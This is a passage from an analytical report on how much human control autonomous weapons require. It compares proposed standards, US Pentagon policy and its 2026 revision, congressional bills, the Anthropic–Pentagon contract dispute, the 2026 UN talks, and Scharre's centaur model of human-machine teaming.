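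His most concrete suggestion is an interface that forces the operator to think. Before approving an attack, for example, the operator might have to consult other sources to check that there are no civilians near the target. This addresses the operator's understanding more directly than a minimum number of seconds does. If the check takes three minutes, one operator can approve at most 20 attacks an hour. A quicker check would be acceptable if it still established whether civilians were nearby.

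Holland Michel also suggests that investigators judge an operator's mindfulness after an attack harms civilians. They would ask whether the operator was attentive, and whether they trusted the software without question or dismissed it without good reason. Courts judge whether someone acted with reasonable care in a similar way.

He calls the standard measurable but proposes no way of measuring it. Even a forced check can become a habit, with operators opening the second source and closing it without reading it. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. That would be a serious problem for a crew with a missile approaching, yet he makes no exception for missile defence.

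### The rules applied to the four test cases

Most of the proposals don't discuss all four cases, so several entries in the table come from applying their wording.

| What the rule fixes | Fire-and-forget missile | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Analyst approving a software list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of supervision (Sharkey) | Fails: a person chooses the target, but nobody can abort the attack | Fails: level 4 | Fails: level 5 | Passes at level 2 with enough time; fails at level 3 |
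| Default and exceptions (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | Passes at level 1 if the operator picked the target | Passes once states agree on an exception | Fails, unless the area and time are extremely narrow | Passes at level 2; needs an exception at level 3 |
| Limits on use (ICRC) | Not covered if the missile locks on to a chosen target | Passes if the crew supervises it and civilians stay clear | Doubtful: radars are suitable targets, but nobody supervises the drone | Not covered |
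| Five seconds (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Probably not covered, since a person selects the target | Excluded as urgent defence | Fails without a waiver | Probably not covered; if it is, five seconds per target is enough |
| Whole process (Deveraux) | Not covered: a person selects the target | Treated as teamwork | Passes if certified staff planned the attack | Not covered |
| Attention (Holland Michel) | Passes if the operator checks the target carefully | Fails for each shot, though the crew can think before activating the gun | Fails when the drone selects its target | Depends on whether the analyst really checks |

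The proposals differ most clearly over the Harpy. Deveraux would allow a planning staff to supply all the human judgement before launch, while most of the other proposals require someone to take part after launch or to have chosen the particular radar. A version of the drone that showed its operator each radar and waited for approval would meet the five-second rule, but an enemy could defeat it by jamming the link. The risk of jamming is one reason militaries want weapons that can finish an attack alone.

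The ICRC's and Deveraux's proposals cover only weapons that select their own targets, so neither applies to an analyst who approves hundreds of names for ordinary bombs. A military could therefore comply with either one by keeping a person at the end of the process, however little that person did. Sharkey's levels and Holland Michel's standard would cover the analyst, but they depend on how well the analyst deliberates, which is hard for others to establish.

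### Checking compliance from outside

Rival states would want evidence that the other side was following a rule, but a weapon's appearance provides very little. The ICRC pointed out in 2021 that a software upgrade or just a change of doctrine could let many remote-controlled weapons attack on their own.

The 1997 treaty on landmines bans anti-personnel mines that a victim sets off but, as Human Rights Watch notes, not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. This rule is easier to verify than one requiring human approval for a drone's attacks, because an inspector can look for a fuze that reacts to a footstep. A drone may contain the same camera, computer and explosive whether or not its software waits for approval, and the owner could install different software after the inspector left.

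Examining an attack afterwards may not show whether a person or software controlled the weapon. The released video of the Spiderweb operation, for example, did not settle whether pilots or software flew the final approach. Compliance with the ICRC's limits is hard to verify for the same reason, although outsiders can often see what a weapon hit and where. A piloted drone may lawfully attack a soldier in a town, so a strike there breaks the proposed rules only if the drone was autonomous. A physical limit would be easier to check, since a drone that carries fuel for only ten minutes cannot search for longer, whatever its orders.

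Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that states declare the weapons for which they want an exception and explain why it applies. Other governments could then compare the declaration with what manufacturers advertise. Amoroso and Tamburrini also take up a proposal by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, under which states would keep a record of every engagement. A treaty organisation could request the records if it had enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation, but it might struggle to find that evidence without the records. The suspected state would itself hold the records, and it would have military secrets to protect and a motive to alter the records.

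Counting attacks would not expose violations of the five-second rule, because a military with 100 operators on duty could approve 72,000 attacks an hour without breaking it, far more than it could carry out. The rule is better suited to American law, for which it was intended, because Congress could demand the waivers and time stamps. Deveraux's framework would also produce certificates, orders and incident reports that American investigators could audit, but a foreign government would normally see none of them.

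Mindfulness is the hardest to verify, even for investigators with full access. A log could show that the operator kept the drone footage on screen for three minutes, but not whether the operator spent that time looking for civilians.

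## What governments have agreed to so far

No treaty requires a person to approve an autonomous weapon's attacks, or even to be able to stop them. The closest precedent is the 1997 landmine treaty, which in effect requires a soldier to set off any anti-personnel mine. For other weapons, only the general laws of war apply, and states disagree about whether those laws already imply a human role. Some governments have added policies for their own forces.

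### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is an internal order that binds the American armed forces, but the Pentagon can change or waive it without a vote in Congress. Its main rule is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force.

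To support this rule, the U.S. Department of Defense requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or seek an operator's input before continuing. Its controls must show a trained operator which actions the person performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off.

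Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the place of use requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that fire only at objects and defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The directive does not forbid a supervised gun that selects people as targets, but such a gun would need the full review.

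Fire-and-forget missiles and the Phalanx therefore need no senior review, but a new American version of the Harpy would. The directive does not cover the analyst's target list, because software that only proposes targets is not a weapon system.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Such a requirement would contradict the rest of the directive, which defines autonomous weapons as ones that attack without further human action and sets out how officials may approve these weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the required judgement is about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not mean manual control. An officer can decide all of this before launching a Harpy. The word "appropriate" leaves further room for interpretation. A 2018 US government paper called it "a flexible term" and said the right level could differ between weapons, kinds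 of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is true only if the loop includes the decision to launch the weapon. In the usual sense of the phrase, the directive lets the Pentagon approve weapons with no human in the loop.

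The 2023 revision changed little of this. Michael Horowitz, who had earlier written with Scharre about meaningful human control, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the text at the time. He called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The change has no obvious effect, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

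Congress requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and to notify Congress of waivers, which the deputy secretary can grant for "urgent military need". The secretary must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The public gets much less information, and as of March 2026 senior officials had not confirmed publicly whether the United States had developed such a weapon.

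*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Officials said that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target-recognition systems. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's AI principles and responsible-AI strategy, so some of these lapses may also breach the directive.

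### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is part of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It does not mention human judgement over the use of force. Corrective action could mean stopping an attack in progress, or it could mean reviewing the damage and correcting the software before the next attack, which would not help the people hit by the first. The memorandum puts more weight on the chain of command, so it fits the accountability argument for human control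 better than the argument that someone should catch errors.

A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected to the deadline in a letter to the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could also try to trigger such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. These risks are a military reason for careful testing, separate from the ethical arguments. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably. He still thought that Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

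The Pentagon's update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. Officials may have finished one without releasing it, since they have to notify Congress but not the public. The 2023 text remains the best evidence of what American policy requires.

The military also revised its doctrine for choosing targets, which guides staffs planning attacks. Bloomberg obtained internal documents about the change, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), relaying the Western coverage in Chinese, reports that people initiate actions under the present rules, but that the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might also require fully autonomous systems.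 A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, said the revision followed a multi-year review.

These accounts are second-hand and translated, so the exact wording is uncertain. If they are accurate, the doctrine keeps a person in the loop for now but prepares to move to a person on the loop. "Under human control" would then describe a much weaker role than it does today.

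### Draft laws in Congress

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives more detail about what it involves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it fails. The system must send them enough data to monitor it and keep a record of how it selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

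The committee took most of this from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would require personnel to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons that use AI and to keep a way to switch them off. It exempts mines and supervised defences against incoming missiles, so it would change little for a Phalanx crew.

The bill also allows exemptions for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to determine that such a weapon was safer and more reliable for its purpose than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision, and then notify the congressional defence committees. Any one of these committees could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. A loitering drone that its operators cannot recall would probably need this exemption.

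This resembles Crootof's view that a control requirement should give way when it makes attacks more dangerous. It also answers a question she left open by putting the burden of proof on the government that wants less control. But the bill does not specify whose safety counts. An unsupervised drone might be safer for American crews, who could stay far from the target, while putting more civilians at risk than a piloted aircraft.

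The most puzzling part of the bill is its definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which sorts autonomous weapons into two levels of risk but does not state how much human judgement either requires. A level 1 weapon poses little or no danger to life if it fails, and a level 2 weapon poses moderate or high danger. A later clause bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and it is hard to see how anyone could apply that ban under this definition. The requirements to monitor weapons and keep a means of stopping them are much easier to enforce.

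Enforcement would also depend on testing. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the weapons work as expected against realistic opponents. The Arms Control Association notes that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The House version would apply to earlier stages of targeting. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover AI that plans operations, develops targets or recommends attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". He argues that planning staffs include people with different kinds of expertise who check one another, while nobody can easily see how software reached the same decision. The House text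 would bring the analyst's list of targets under the Pentagon's rules for the first time, but their strength would depend on what the department wrote.

These clauses are still proposals. NOTUS reported that the Senate bill had yet to reach the floor in June. Indirect evidence suggests that Congress had not finished by the end of November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a memo of 30 November that covers what to do if Congress does not pass legislation for a new command for drones and robots. The Senate draft would create a similar command.

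### A limit sought by a supplier

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to obtain a minimum of human control through its contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to relax its usage rules but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so a contract for all lawful purposes could have allowed them.

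The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. Because this argument is about errors, it gives no reason to keep a person involved once the systems become reliable, unlike the argument that only a human should decide to take a life.

The limit would have had little immediate effect on weapons. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Claude reportedly helped American forces find targets in the Iran war, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover software that leaves the final approval to a person.

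The government refused Anthropic's terms. The administration ended the company's federal contract on 27 February 2026, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it regards as a threat to security. The dispute went to court, and a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in March. An appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's emergency request for a stay in April.

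The later rulings differed because they concerned designations under different laws. In August the California court ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

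The two rulings show that a supplier's minimum is fragile, because the customer can look for another supplier, but neither settles how much human control a weapon needs. The June memorandum weakens a supplier's minimum further by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that obtained a promise from the White House about autonomous weapons would then have no technical means of enforcing it.

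### Britain, other allies and China

The United Kingdom uses two phrases that others treat as alternatives. Its military rules on AI require "appropriate human oversight", while its wider policy commits the country to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The wider policy adopts the campaigners' goal but, like the American directive, lets the amount of human involvement vary. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases requires a person to approve every attack.

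In a joint statement at the UN talks in September 2025, 42 states advocated meaningful human control, according to The Cove. Australia did not join the statement. Its defence department's AI policy, published in March 2026, does not explain what a commander must do before accepting a target that software has recommended.

The website The Cove describes an imaginary Australian officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software recommends. The software gives a confidence of 0.94, and intelligence staff whom the officer has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. The officer asks the legal adviser whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's. In practice, according to The Cove, Australian commanders use whichever standard the ally has built into the software. Two governments can therefore publish different policies on human control while their officers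 approve targets in the same way.

China supports a ban but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper appears to require all five, so a drone with an off switch would fall outside the ban even if nobody was watching it. So would a Harpy, because it does not learn. China would allow other autonomous weapons that remained under human control, so its position also depends on what "control" means.

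### The UN talks

All these governments take part in the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of experts has been drafting possible rules. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the chair had listed among the duties specific to autonomous weapons.

In September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold, whose organisation favours a treaty, calls heavily watered down. He blames the United States and Russia for weakening the text a few words at a time. He does not quote the changed passages, so it is unclear from his account whether the phrase about judgement and control is still in the report. Even if it is, it does not bind anyone, because the experts can only recommend text to the convention's members.

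The members met in Geneva in November for a review conference, which could have ordered negotiations on a treaty. A bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the effort, arguing that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so one member's objection can block a proposal that a large majority supports.

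The United States preferred voluntary norms. It has promoted a nonbinding political declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. One reason it gave in 2018 was that automated targeting could hit military objects more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Officials have also said that they may have to develop autonomous weapons if rivals do.

Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and that any outcome must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The first argument does not explain why Russia opposed negotiations so firmly, since a treaty that only restated existing law would place few new limits on it. The pro-treaty states had even accepted drafts that relied mainly on existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Russia may have feared new prohibitions or, as its delegation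 reportedly said, may have had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

Løvold describes how the proposal shrank over the last two days:

1. The original text would have launched negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to be finished by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon a new version proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and delegates soon shortened it to "protocol".
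3. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without one.
4. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

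Supporters of a treaty made their larger concession when they agreed to call it an "instrument", which leaves its legal force open. Russia's later refusal to accept the word "negotiate" attracted the most attention but was a smaller loss for them. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" also matters, because the experts no longer have an explicit instruction to draft any.

The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for the experts to work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The experts now have to produce an instrument rather than only discuss one, but they must do so by consensus, and states would need consensus again to adopt it as a protocol.

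The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, partly because autonomous weapons are unpredictable. A voluntary framework would let each military decide how much unpredictability to accept.

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s, when they could not get a full ban through the same consensus process. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could require a strict minimum of human involvement, because no opponent could veto it. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States has still not joined the landmine treaty.

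## The centaur model and the claim of a false choice

Paul Scharre thinks a person and a machine working together usually fight better than either alone, so a military rarely has to choose between human control and the benefits of automation. American officials who say they may need autonomous weapons if rivals build them assume that human control puts a military at a disadvantage, which Scharre disputes.

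Scharre's article "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation" appeared in the spring 2016 issue of the Temple International & Comparative Law Journal, alongside Crootof's proposal for a floor. Scharre (2016) makes the same argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The name comes from the centaur of Greek myth, which has a man's head and torso on a horse's body. In a centaur team, the human likewise leads, and the machine supplies speed and strength.

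### Why a team should beat either alone

The argument has five steps:

1. Machines are faster, more precise and more consistent than people.
2. Machines are brittle, meaning that they can fail badly in conditions their designers did not plan for.
3. People are slower and less consistent, but they can adapt to the unexpected and judge whether an attack is justified.
4. Designers can divide an attack into tasks and give each task to whichever does it better.
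5. A team organised in this way will outperform people or machines working alone, and people can stay in control of it.

Scharre supports the first step by pointing to guided munitions, which he credits with dramatically reducing civilian casualties. He supports the second with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles in September 1983 to be a false alarm. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". People can also disregard an instruction that makes no sense. For example, a soldier who recognises target coordinates as his own base will assume that someone has made a mistake.

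The second step is the most dated. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, expected machines to keep these limits "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks, and those advances have since happened. Trained software is still brittle, so the premise isn't false. But brittleness now has to be measured in each system rather than assumed of all machines.

The fifth step needs more than the other four. Dividing a task means that the machine must at some point hand over to a person, who may check its work carelessly or too late. Scharre accepts this, writing that operators who trust the machine too much are in the loop "in name only". He wants training and a military culture that make operators exercise judgement. His claim is therefore about well-designed teams with well-prepared people, and adding a person to a system is not enough to create such a team.

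He also limits the argument to safety. He assumes that commanders could use some autonomous weapons lawfully, and asks what makes human control effective, leaving aside what makes it "meaningful". A team could pass his test and still fail Article 36's if, for example, its operators could not find out why the software had proposed a target.

### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

To decide which tasks to automate, Scharre separates three roles that people now play in an attack. The essential operator performs a task the weapon needs in order to work. The moral agent judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the expected harm to civilians. The fail-safe steps in when the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes. Amoroso and Tamburrini's roles are similar, but include answering for the outcome instead of operating the weapon.

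One American strike over Serbia involved all three. On 17 April 1999, two F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar with a missile that a crew member steered using a camera in its nose. The crew launched it at coordinates from headquarters but could not find the radar on the screen. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steering the missile said "I'm ditching in this field" and flew it into empty ground several hundred metres away. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

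The officer was an essential operator because the missile needed a person to steer it. He acted as a moral agent when he decided that destroying the target did not justify hitting a church, and as a fail-safe when he abandoned an attack that was based on bad information.

Designers can separate these roles. A satellite-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, but if it has a data link and a view of the target, a crew could still call off the attack. Scharre finds the same separation outside war. A life-support machine keeps a patient alive while people decide whether to keep it running, and airline pilots let automation do much of the flying but take over if it fails.

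He expects machines to replace people as essential operators in many weapons, often with better results. He thinks the other two roles, fail-safe and moral agent, will be far harder to automate, but for different reasons. People are good fail-safes because they are flexible, an advantage that better machines could remove. They are suited to be moral agents partly because they can be held responsible, and better image recognition would not change that.

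The Serbian example also suggests that the roles are harder to separate than the list implies. The officer saw the steeple because he was steering by the camera. If satellite signals had guided the missile, he would have had less reason to watch the screen in the last 12 seconds. Automating the first role can therefore weaken the other two, even if the weapon still has an abort button. Scharre warns in a footnote that the time pressure that leads militaries to automate a weapon may also leave people too little time to judge or intervene.

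### The gun that waits for approval

Scharre's model of a good team is the C-RAM, the Phalanx's land-based relative, which guards American bases. It works in this order:

1. Radars detect an incoming round and track it.
2. Software marks off a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft nearby.
3. An operator checks that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.
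4. The operator presses a button to authorise the attack.
5. The gun aims and fires.

The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator is there to handle whatever the software's designers did not foresee. American forces developed the system after Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which helps explain why they wanted two separate protections. Scharre thinks the gun is technically able, at least in theory, to do the whole job safely and lawfully by itself.

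The benefit Scharre stresses most is that an operator limits how far an error can spread. He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before anyone corrects it. Suppose a software fault makes a gun mistake friendly helicopters for rockets, and it can attack one every ten seconds. An operator who must approve each attack might wrongly approve the first, learn what happened and refuse the second. If the gun fires unless someone stops it, and the operator needs 40 seconds to understand the fault, it could attack four helicopters. Unsupervised, it could continue until it ran out of ammunition or targets. If many weapons shared the fault, a military could lose a large part of its own force, a danger he calls mass fratricide.

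He compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. But those circuit breakers are automatic, and by his account they tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. A gun could likewise lock itself after two shots until someone restarted it. This would limit the damage without anyone approving each attack, so the analogy supports a forced pause better than it supports a human decision.

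The C-RAM is also a narrow example. The gun only shoots at incoming shells and rockets, so its operator is a fail-safe and hardly a moral agent. Scharre also doesn't cite a case in which an operator caught an error that the software missed. The example shows that engineers can combine fast automation with human approval, but not how much the approval contributes.

### When there is no time or no signal

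Scharre concedes that people cannot always approve each attack. The first obstacle is speed. When missiles or rockets arrive in large numbers, operators can only be "on the loop", supervising the weapon and intervening if needed, and several wrongful attacks may happen before anyone reacts.

He considers this tolerable today largely because the people are close to the weapon. A ship's crew is connected to its gun by cable and can physically disable it. A crew supervising the same gun from another continent would depend on software and a radio link, and a hacker who made the gun misfire might also be able to lock them out. Two weapons that both have a person on the loop can therefore carry very different risks.

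Lost communications are a harder problem, because a person who cannot reach a weapon is neither in nor on the loop. Scharre describes three ways to program a vehicle for this situation:

| If the link fails | Attacks on targets a person approved earlier | Lethal self-defence | Attacks on new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Limited | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

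Only the last of these abandons human control over offensive attacks, and Scharre doubts that militaries need it. Jamming seldom cuts every link. A crewed vehicle a short distance behind the uncrewed ones might still reach them over a short-range connection that resists jamming, and its crew could approve each target. This is a reasonable solution for an aircraft or tank formation, but it works less well underwater. It also works less well where the crewed vehicle would be within the enemy's range, because protecting the crew was one reason to send uncrewed vehicles.

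He is most sceptical of autonomous weapons that attack people. Attackers on foot move so slowly compared with missiles that a defender loses very little by waiting for a person's approval. Where jamming is heavy, the useful targets also tend to be radars, launchers and aircraft.

RAND's *Killer Robots: Moral Concerns vs. Military Advantages*, a commentary from November 2016, suggests building weapons with adjustable autonomy, which would keep a person in the loop today but let commanders remove that person if circumstances change. It argues that American moral views are likely to depend on context, and that renouncing full autonomy in favour of teaming would be a mistake. Adjustable autonomy keeps a military's options open, but it postpones the decision. A commander who is losing a battle would have strong reasons to switch the weapon to full autonomy and little chance to find out whether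 it was safe.

In *Hands on the Trigger*, Americans for Responsible Innovation adds a reason for concern about that switch. The group argues that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions in which current AI is most fragile and operators are most inclined to defer to it. If so, Scharre's exceptions include the situations in which a weapon most needs a fail-safe and a person is least able to provide one.

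### What became of centaur chess

The image of the centaur came to warfare from chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he organised a form of the game in which people could consult chess programs while they played. In 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament against grandmasters and powerful machines. Breaking Defense reported that Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, told this story in a speech in November 2015 to explain why he wanted people and machines to fight together. Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, drew the same lesson that month, writing that human-machine teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well" (CNAS, 2015).

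Most of the evidence for the first half of that sentence came from a short period. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* counts eight large tournaments between 2005 and 2008 that let players use computers without restriction. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams in these events outperformed both the best people and the best programs. The programs were already stronger than any human, but players said they could still tell when their own judgement was better.

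The human partner sometimes contributed method or judgment rather than chess skill. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse method. Often the person's main job was to decide which program to trust when two disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper on military wargames, cites Kasparov's observation that people began by setting strategy and ended up doing "quality control" on the computer's moves.

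Chess programs then improved a great deal. In late 2017 AlphaZero, which used a neural network, played 100 games against the leading program, Stockfish, winning 28 and losing none. Stockfish later adopted a neural network in version 12 and gained about 130 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). Under the standard Elo formula, a program with a 130-point lead would score about 68% of the points against the older version, which was already far stronger than any human.

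People no longer add anything to such programs in ordinary play. Marginal Revolution reports that software has even taken over choosing between programs, which was once a useful role for the human. Correspondence chess allows more time for human judgement, since players have days to consider a move. Even so, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written by a player, puts the game's competitive days in the past and treats its decline as a warning to doctors, lawyers and accountants.

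Scharre had partly foreseen this in a footnote to his 2016 report. He wrote that people already added nothing in games with less than a minute per move, and might even do harm. He expected that limit to lengthen as computers improved, until people no longer helped however much time they had. The main text still presents chess as "an example of the future of cognition", but if the footnote is right, chess shows a stage that human-machine teams pass through.

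One more recent study supports the other side. Shoresh combined Maia, a program trained to play chess like a person, with the much stronger Leela and found that the team could potentially gain a lot from the weaker partner if it always followed the right program. But a network trained in the study to choose between them did better than a chess expert's knowledge. So the weaker player's ideas may still be useful, but a human may not be the right one to choose among them.

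*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviews 84 groups of recent chess studies and distinguishes between a machine helping a person play better and the pair playing better than the machine alone. Only the second result would support Scharre's fifth step. When soldiers find more targets with software than without it, that shows only that the software helps them.

### If the machine's weaknesses shrink

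A simple calculation shows why a human reviewer can go from helping to hindering. Suppose 10% of the attacks that software proposes are wrong, and a reviewer stops half of the wrong ones but also 1% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the software alone would make 100 errors. With the reviewer there would be 59, made up of 50 wrongful attacks that get through and nine correct ones that the reviewer blocks.

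Now suppose engineers reduce the software's error rate to 1% and the reviewer performs as before. The software alone makes ten errors. The reviewer stops five of them but blocks about ten correct attacks, so the team makes about 15 errors. With these invented figures, the reviewer reduces total errors only if the software is wrong more than about 2% of the time. In practice that threshold may be higher, because people check less carefully when a machine is almost always right.

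That would settle the matter in chess, where every error counts towards the same result, but in war one kind of error may be much worse than the other. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer is still worth having if a wrongful attack is more than about twice as bad as a missed one. Bombing a church is probably much worse than letting a radar survive until the next day. For a gun defending a base, however, a missed shot may let a mortar round kill people. Human review is easiest to justify for attacks that can wait, but Scharre's main example is a weapon whose attacks can't be delayed.

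Average error rates also hide the failures that worry him most. A system might be right 99.9% of the time and then be wrong about everything for an hour because an enemy has found a way to deceive it. An ordinary trial would be unlikely to reveal this weakness. Chess programs are less exposed to this problem because the rules never change and they can practise against themselves millions of times. In war, an enemy can change tactics, disguise vehicles or interfere with sensors, so people may remain useful in combat for much longer than they did in chess.

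Chess has no equivalent of the moral agent either, because sacrificing a pawn wrongs nobody. The history of centaur chess is therefore evidence about two of Scharre's roles, operator and fail-safe, but provides little evidence about whether a person should decide to kill.

### Machines that lead and people who follow

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke accept that people and machines will fight in teams but doubt that the people will lead them. They use the minotaur, the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body, to represent a team in which a machine makes the decisions and people carry them out.

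Sparrow and Henschke use Scharre's fourth step to argue against his fifth. They note that AI researchers expected abstract thought to be the hard part, but machines learned to plan and calculate long before they could reliably walk across rough ground or pick up unfamiliar objects. They argue that if machines are better at thinking and people at physical work, assigning each task to whichever does it better puts the machine in charge.

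Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software determines what to ship and sends instructions to workers' handheld devices on what to collect and where. It also assigns goods to wherever workers can collect them most quickly, so workers could not find anything without it. Long-haul lorry drivers follow routes that software assigns, while sensors report their speed and driving to the same system.

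Sparrow and Henschke think military writers have missed this because the best-known military robots fly. Drones meet few obstacles in the air and do not need hands. Ground forces have to cross mud and rubble, carry ammunition, build defences and clear buildings, and sailors have to load weapons and repair engines. Machines do most of this poorly but are much better at combining reports from drones, satellites and intercepted signals to find and rank targets. A team is a minotaur when people haul and load the guns while a computer chooses the targets and aims.

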